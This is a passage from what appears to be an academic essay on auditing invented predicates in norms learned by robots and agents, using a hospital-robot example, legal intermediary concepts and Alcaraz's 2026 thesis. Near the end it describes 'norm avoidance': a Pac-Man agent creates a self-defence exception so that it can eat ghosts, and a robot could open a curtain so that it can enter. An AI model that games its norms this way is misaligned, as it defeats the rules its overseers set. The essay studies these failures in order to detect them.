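Another option is to have separate networks process separate parts of the image. If one network receives only the traffic light and another only the road, all 26 of the car's shortcuts disappear. This does not always remove every shortcut. If the task is to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* counts 15 shortcuts for a network that receives both switches at once. One remains when the network reads each switch separately, because reversing both readings does not change the answer. The designer also has to know which part of the image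 shows what.

More varied tasks can replace labels, as they did for Pannacci and colleagues, but someone has to write them, and their answers must differ under the rival concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* considers a learner that sees the digits 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and the digits 3 and 2 with the sum 5. It states that also giving the learner the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading of the digits. But a learner that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product right. Adding the question "is the first digit larger?" would expose the swap, much as "A, then B" exposes a swap of two places.

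Leakage needs a different remedy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept to true or false before using it. Rounding turns both 0.93 and 0.98 into "true", so the hospital network's accuracy would fall from 95% to 75%. That is a substantial loss, but it reveals that the vocabulary lacks a concept, which the leakage had hidden. A network could still pass extra information by reporting *daytime* as false on the 10 visits, but checking the times of those visits would expose this. Rounding does not help with the trolley, because a true-or-false predicate can still track the wrong object.

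*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the opposite approach of adding unlabelled concepts so that extra information does not have to be encoded in the named ones. The added concepts are in effect invented perceptual predicates, so someone then has to find out what they mean.

A learner can also keep several rival predicates and ask a person when the predicates disagree. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a method, bears, which trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. One network might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all would recognise green lights, so disagreement between the networks indicates which concepts are unreliable. Asking people to label the most uncertain concepts worked better than standard ways of choosing what to label.

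In the hospital, networks that track the curtain and networks that track the trolley would agree on all 40 visits. They would first disagree at a room with a closed curtain and no trolley, and the robot could then ask before entering. If this happened on one visit in 200 and the robot made 40 visits a day, staff would answer about one question every five days. The main weakness is that the robot will not ask if every network has learned to detect the trolley.

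### Whether the right extension is enough

If the trolley is present exactly when the curtain is closed for as long as the robot works on the ward, both norms lead to the same actions, so one could argue that it does not matter which predicate the robot uses. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* similarly concedes that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people need only accurate answers that comply with the rule. This argument is good when the rule is fixed and the setting does not change.

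Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the car's concepts in an autonomous ambulance, whose rule allows it to ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will then drive on when people are in the road. The extension of "red light" was already wrong in the car, but the error didn't affect its actions because its rule required stopping for both pedestrians and red lights. This means the car's correct actions were no evidence that the predicate had the right extension.

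The trolley predicate has the right extension in the log, but that depends on where clinicians usually leave their trolleys. Suppose they start leaving them in the corridor, and 10 of the robot's next 40 visits fall during examinations. The robot will enter on all 10, making as many errors as it would with no new predicate. The trolley detector would still work perfectly, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

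The curtain predicate has the same weakness. If the ward replaces its curtains with folding screens, a robot with the curtain norm will also enter during examinations. Staff probably objected because a clinician was examining the patient, and a closed curtain is only a sign of that. The 40 verdicts do not include reasons, so someone would have to ask the staff.

A predicate that only coincides with the intended one may be acceptable when mistakes do little harm and someone checks that the two still coincide. The robot could record both the curtain and the trolley and report the first visit on which they differ, but its designers would first have to think of recording the trolley.

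## Auditing invented predicates as parts of a norm

A rule can predict every objection in a log and still be useless as a norm. Suppose the hospital robot left within ten seconds on exactly the 10 visits that drew objections, because staff sent it away. A learner could invent a predicate for "short visit" and use it to get all 40 verdicts right. But the robot finds out how long a visit lasts only after entering, so the predicate cannot help it decide whether to enter.

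People must be able to tell in advance whether a norm applies, and to dispute its application. A nurse who believes the curtain was open needs evidence other than the output of the curtain detector. The ward must also be able to change the norm, for example to exempt urgent medicine, which is hard if nobody knows which part of the rule to edit.

Some formal definitions of a norm don't require it to be readable. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function that classifies an agent's history as compliant or violating, so a neural network with millions of weights would satisfy their definition as well as their readable rules do.

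### Concepts that link facts to duties

Legal systems have long used terms that connect facts to duties. Purchase or inheritance makes someone the owner of a house, and an owner may live in it, sell it or demand it back from a squatter. In *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, Lindahl and Odelstad (2006) call terms such as "ownership" intermediaries because they link legal grounds to legal consequences.

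The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross illustrated the idea in 1951 with an imaginary tribe, the Noît-cif ("fiction" backwards). Brożek (2015), in *On tû-tû*, sets out the tribe's rules, which look like this in the notation of logic programs:

```
tutu(X) :- met_mother_in_law(X).
tutu(X) :- killed_totem_animal(X).
tutu(X) :- ate_chiefs_food(X).
must_be_purified(X) :- tutu(X).
unfit_for_combat(X) :- tutu(X).
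unfit_for_hunting(X) :- tutu(X).
```

Without the word "tû-tû", the tribe would need nine rules, one for each pairing of an act with a consequence. In general, an intermediary replaces p·n rules with p + n, where p is the number of grounds and n the number of consequences. Brożek lists seven ways to become an owner and nine things an owner may do, so using ownership as an intermediary reduces 63 rules to 16.

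Ross argued that "tû-tû" refers to nothing. If it means "has done one of the three acts", the first three rules are trivially true. If it means "is subject to the consequences", the last three are. If it means the acts in some rules and the consequences in others, nobody can validly combine the rules. He concluded that the word only shortens the list of rules, and that "ownership" does the same.

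Brożek replies that this argument proves too much. If the tribe must worship totem animals, and lions and tigers are totem animals, the same reasoning would show that "totem animal" refers to nothing. Lindahl and Odelstad more usefully distinguish a term that lacks independent meaning from a meaningless one, since a term's meaning can consist in how the rules use it.

On this view, understanding a term requires knowing both its grounds and its consequences. Lindahl and Odelstad use the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of an old insult for Germans. Its ground is German nationality, and its consequence is that the person is cruel. Someone who rejects the word may agree about who is German but refuses to infer that they are cruel. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a predicate is true of the right cases still has to check which consequences the norms attach to it.

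Lindahl and Odelstad make this precise. The *weakest ground* of a term m is a condition that implies m and is implied by every other ground of m. The *strongest consequence* of m is a condition that is implied by m and implies every other consequence of m. For "tû-tû", the weakest ground is having done at least one of the three acts, and the strongest consequence is all three penalties together.

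Formally, an invented predicate can play the same part. The bodies of a predicate's defining rules state its grounds, and the norms that use it state its consequences. Programs for norm-following agents already use terms of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) combines ordinary norms with "counts-as" norms, which define the terms. For example, a car may turn right at a red light if it is safe, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. In Neufeld's test on a version of Pac-Man, a duty to be "benevolent" produced the same behaviour as a plain ban on eating ghosts. People wrote these definitions, but a learner could produce rules of the same form.

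An invented predicate is less suited to another role Brożek gives intermediaries, guiding decisions about new cases. He imagines that someone kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. The elders can see that the case resembles both killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food, so they would probably order purification. A robot with the rules above would conclude that the killer is not tû-tû, because none of the three grounds applies. People could extend an invented predicate as the elders do only if they could see why its grounds belong together, but a learner may have combined them just because this made its rules shorter.

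### Unfolding the definition

The audit described here combines familiar techniques from logic, statistics and software engineering. It is a proposal and not an established standard.

An auditor starts by unfolding a defined predicate. In the tribe's case this produces the nine longer rules, which a reader can judge separately. Someone might accept that a person who eats the chief's food needs purification but see no reason to keep that person from hunting. The six shorter rules make this choice easy to miss, because approving them means approving all nine pairings.

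Unfolding can make a rule set much longer. If a rule uses an invented predicate k times and the predicate has r defining rules, unfolding turns that one rule into rᵏ rules. The growth is faster when invented predicates build on one another. Suppose each has two defining rules, and each of these uses the predicate in the layer below twice:

| Layers of invented predicates | Rules as learned | Rules after unfolding |
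|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 128 |
| 4 | 8 | 32,768 |

32,768 rules are too many to read, so an auditor can instead unfold one layer at a time or have the program print only the rules that led to a particular verdict. With four layers, one verdict takes at most 15 rule applications (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). Explaining why a norm did *not* apply takes more work, because the program has to show that every alternative failed.

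Negation sometimes makes unfolding easier and sometimes blocks it. The leap-year program that NOPI learned has three rules and two invented predicates, and it unfolds into two rules:

```
leapyear(Year) :- divisible4(Year), not divisible100(Year).
leapyear(Year) :- divisible4(Year), divisible400(Year).
```

An auditor cannot unfold NOPI's rule for "all the cones are red" in the same language. Its invented predicate means "there is a cone that is not red", and ordinary logic-program rules can negate that whole condition only if it has a name. The auditor has to write the unfolded rule in a richer logic or in words.

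Recursive predicates resist unfolding altogether. A hospital might define the patients at risk of infection like this:

```
at_risk(X) :- contact(X,Y), infectious(Y).
at_risk(X) :- contact(X,Y), at_risk(Y).
```

Replacing `at_risk` in the second rule with its definition produces a rule about chains of two contacts and another rule that still contains `at_risk`. Each further replacement adds a longer chain and leaves the predicate in place. On a ward with 20 patients, the auditor could stop at chains of 19 contacts, because any longer chain would repeat a patient, but that list would miss longer chains on a larger ward. The auditor can more easily check the two rules directly, by asking whether one contact is enough to put someone at risk and whether the risk passes along a chain of any length.

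### Testing a classifier on new cases

Unfolding stops at a perceptual predicate, so auditors have to check whether its classifier picks out the same cases as people do. They can draw new cases at random, ask people to judge them without seeing the classifier's output, and count the disagreements.

If the classifier disagrees with people in a fraction e of all cases, the probability of finding no disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability falls to 5% when e is just under 1%. So if 300 random cases produce no disagreement, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A stricter limit takes more cases:

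| Upper limit on disagreement (95% confidence) | Cases needed, with no disagreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single disagreement in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor also needs new cases for each retest. A classifier with a disagreement rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing with 300 cases. If a team tested 20 such classifiers to find one that passed, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding.

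A classifier can have a low overall error rate and still be useless if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a norm concerns an event that happens on one visit in 1,000. A detector that never fires would be wrong only on those visits, so it would pass a test of 300 random visits about 74% of the time. To find out how often the detector misses the event, the auditor needs 300 cases in which the event happened. A robot that makes 40 visits a day would take about 20 years to collect them. In practice someone would have to stage most of the cases, and the measured miss rate might not apply to real events, because staged ones may be easier to recognise.

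Even a large random sample supports a claim only about the conditions it was drawn from. A classifier that detects the trolley instead of the curtain would therefore pass the test for *curtain closed* as long as clinicians kept to the routine that makes the two coincide.

### Changing one feature, then removing the predicate

To find this kind of fault, the auditor needs pairs of cases that differ in only one feature, such as the same room with and without the trolley, and has to stage any cases missing from the log.

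The number of combinations doubles with each suspected feature. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, but changing them one at a time from a single starting scene takes only 11 scenes. This shortcut can miss faults that depend on two features together. Suppose a curtain detector also fires when a trolley is present and the lights are dim. If the starting scene is a bright room with an open curtain and no trolley, adding the trolley or dimming the lights alone would not reveal the fault. Staff who know the ward's routines are more likely to suspect the trolley than someone who sees only the log.

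Such pairs also help in auditing defined predicates, and the definitions show which cases to test. If a norm applies when a river is more than 30% dirty, useful test cases are rivers that are 29% and 31% dirty. People who see no reason to treat the two differently may decide that the learner chose an arbitrary threshold.

The next step is to remove the predicate and see which verdicts change. NOPI's leap-year rules show why the auditor should examine the changed cases as well as count them. Every 400 years include 97 leap years. Without the exception for centuries, the program would count 100, and without the exception to that exception, it would count 96. The second predicate therefore changes only one verdict in 400 years, but without it the program would be wrong about the year 2000. In a norm, a predicate that changes verdicts this rarely might still be an important exception, such as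 one for a fire.

An auditor can also remove the predicate from the vocabulary and run the learner again. This shows whether the data require the predicate at all, whereas deleting it from the finished rule shows what that rule depends on. If the learner still fits the hospital log using *trolley present* instead of *curtain closed*, the log cannot justify choosing the curtain over the trolley.

### Recording versions

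A norm can change while its wording stays the same. When an engineer retrains the robot's curtain detector, this changes what "Do not enter while the curtain is closed" means in practice. Suppose the old and new detectors are each wrong on 1% of visits, but never on the same visit. They are equally accurate, yet they disagree on 2% of visits. At 40 visits a day, the robot's behaviour might change on 292 visits a year.

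Retraining the detector affects every norm that uses it, and so does changing a definition. If someone changes Neufeld's safe distance from one metre to two, every norm that mentions safety changes with it, and a fourth way of becoming tû-tû would add three rules to the unfolded list. Intermediate concepts are useful in large part because people can make such changes in one place, but whoever makes the change needs to know which norms it affects.

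Each version of a predicate should therefore have a record of its definition or weights, its training data, its threshold, its test results and the norms that use it. If a vision-language model evaluates the predicate, the record should also include the model's version and the exact wording of the question it is asked.

Before approving a new version, auditors can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and have people review the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2% of 10,000 images, people need to look at only 200. But this finds only what has changed, so if both versions mistake a folding screen for a curtain, nobody will review the image.

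Staff can dispute a particular decision only if the robot keeps the image, the detector's output and the versions of the predicate and norm it used. On a hospital ward this means storing pictures of patients, so the ward has to weigh staff's ability to dispute decisions against patients' privacy.

### A normative pipeline from March 2026

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, describes a complete pipeline for agents that learn to follow norms. The main system, π-NoCCHIO, works in these steps:

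1. A function that the designer supplies turns the state of the environment into facts.
2. Models of the stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, use counts-as rules to turn these facts into arguments about whether a norm applies.
3. A program works out which arguments survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers.
4. If the agent has broken a norm and the norm's own argument survives, the agent receives a violation signal. It learns to predict violations separately from rewards, so a large reward does not simply cancel out a violation.

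In one example, the norm is "do not stop on the road". Under the taxi company's model, taxis are exempt unless they are out of service. Under the police's model, they also lose the exemption on high-speed roads and near a free parking spot. A reader can follow this debate step by step, but people supplied every term in it.

The norms come from designers or from a norm-mining method that the user chooses. Alcaraz reviews these methods and finds none that works from audio or video. His own algorithm, ARIA, learns only the exceptions to a norm that is already known. It builds a graph whose nodes are values of given attributes, such as "legal crossing: yes", and whose links are attacks between them. It changes one link at a time as it searches for the graph with the fewest errors, and breaks ties by preferring fewer links.

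ARIA comes closest to creating new terms when it divides numerical attributes into ranges, six per attribute in the tests. Alcaraz recommends having an expert define more meaningful values, such as "above the average". He also writes that extracting the basic facts from observations, rather than having a designer supply them, would be a major advance. Invented perceptual predicates could provide those facts, but the predicates would then need an audit.

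ARIA's justifications show why an audit should check more than accuracy. Alcaraz trained two versions of ARIA on 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. Both were 98.4% accurate on the test data. In one case, the car could spare two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally, and both versions spared the two. The first version's justification was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. The second version's justification was only that they were crossing legally, and nothing in its graph could override that. These are different norms, and an auditor might be able to tell them apart with a pair of cases that differ only in the number of children. Alcaraz interprets the justifications himself and leaves for future work a study of how intelligible they are.

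Changing the norms is also difficult. An operator can switch an existing norm on or off after training, but cannot add or rewrite one. Although the symbolic part of the system is easy to edit, the agent has not learned how to respond to a new or changed norm.

The thesis also identifies a danger that the audit steps so far would miss. In *norm avoidance*, an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm so that it can ignore the norm. For example, a Pac-Man agent must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside.

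The hospital norm has a similar loophole. A robot with an arm could open the curtain and then enter. The curtain detector would still be accurate and correctly named, and the norm would still match every verdict in the log. Auditors should therefore also ask whether the robot can make a predicate true or false, and whether doing so would be acceptable. Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent learn to predict when it would itself be responsible for an exception. The best of his three methods produced correct behaviour in all six small test environments, while an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one.

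Several systems include some elements of a human audit. CIGOL, the 1988 program, prompted a teacher to name every predicate it invented, but it learned ordinary definitions, not norms. GenEth involves ethicists in learning a norm, but the ethicists supply the features. Alcaraz's pipeline learns the exceptions to a norm, but from attributes that people chose. A direct test of the audit would give staff a norm containing an invented predicate known to be faulty, such as the trolley detector, and measure how often they find the fault with and without each audit step.

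### Whether the rule or its terms are opaque

Supporters of invented predicates can argue that these predicates keep norms open to inspection, because each has either a definition or an extension that people can test. If a single network instead took a camera image and decided whether to enter, staff could not easily tell whether a mistake came from failing to see the curtain or from learning the wrong rule. With a separate predicate for the curtain, they can check the detector and the rule independently, and engineers can repair the detector without rewriting the norm. Norms already use terms that have no complete definition. A driver who may turn right "if it is safe" has no full list of safe situations, and people settle disputes about the word by discussing cases.

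The opposing argument is that invented predicates only move the opacity from the rule to its terms. The rule "Do not enter while `p3` is true" is short, but if `p3` is a neural network, nearly everything that determines the robot's behaviour is inside `p3`. The short rule may even make people overconfident. Problems such as reasoning shortcuts and concept leakage show that confidence can be misplaced even when the predicate has a familiar name.

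Whether the predicate makes the norm easier to inspect depends largely on whether people can answer the question it is supposed to answer. They can say whether a curtain is closed, so they can measure how often the detector is wrong. If `p3` is one of the numbered symbols in a fully learnable reward machine, there is no such question, so there is no human judgement to compare with the classifier's output. The auditor can still check whether the norm's final verdicts are right, but could do the same with the single network. In that case the objection is correct, and the predicate has not made the norm any easier to inspect.

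The supporters have the better argument when a predicate is defined in terms people already understand and the definition is short enough to check. Their argument partly holds for a perceptual predicate with a clear question, because the tests give real evidence, but only about conditions like those the auditors tried.

A ward can benefit from `p3` without putting it into a norm. Staff could look for what the images in which `p3` is true have in common, and perhaps realise that the missing concept is "a clinician is examining the patient". They could then write the norm in those words and have engineers train a new detector on staff-labelled examples, including examinations without a trolley or a curtain.
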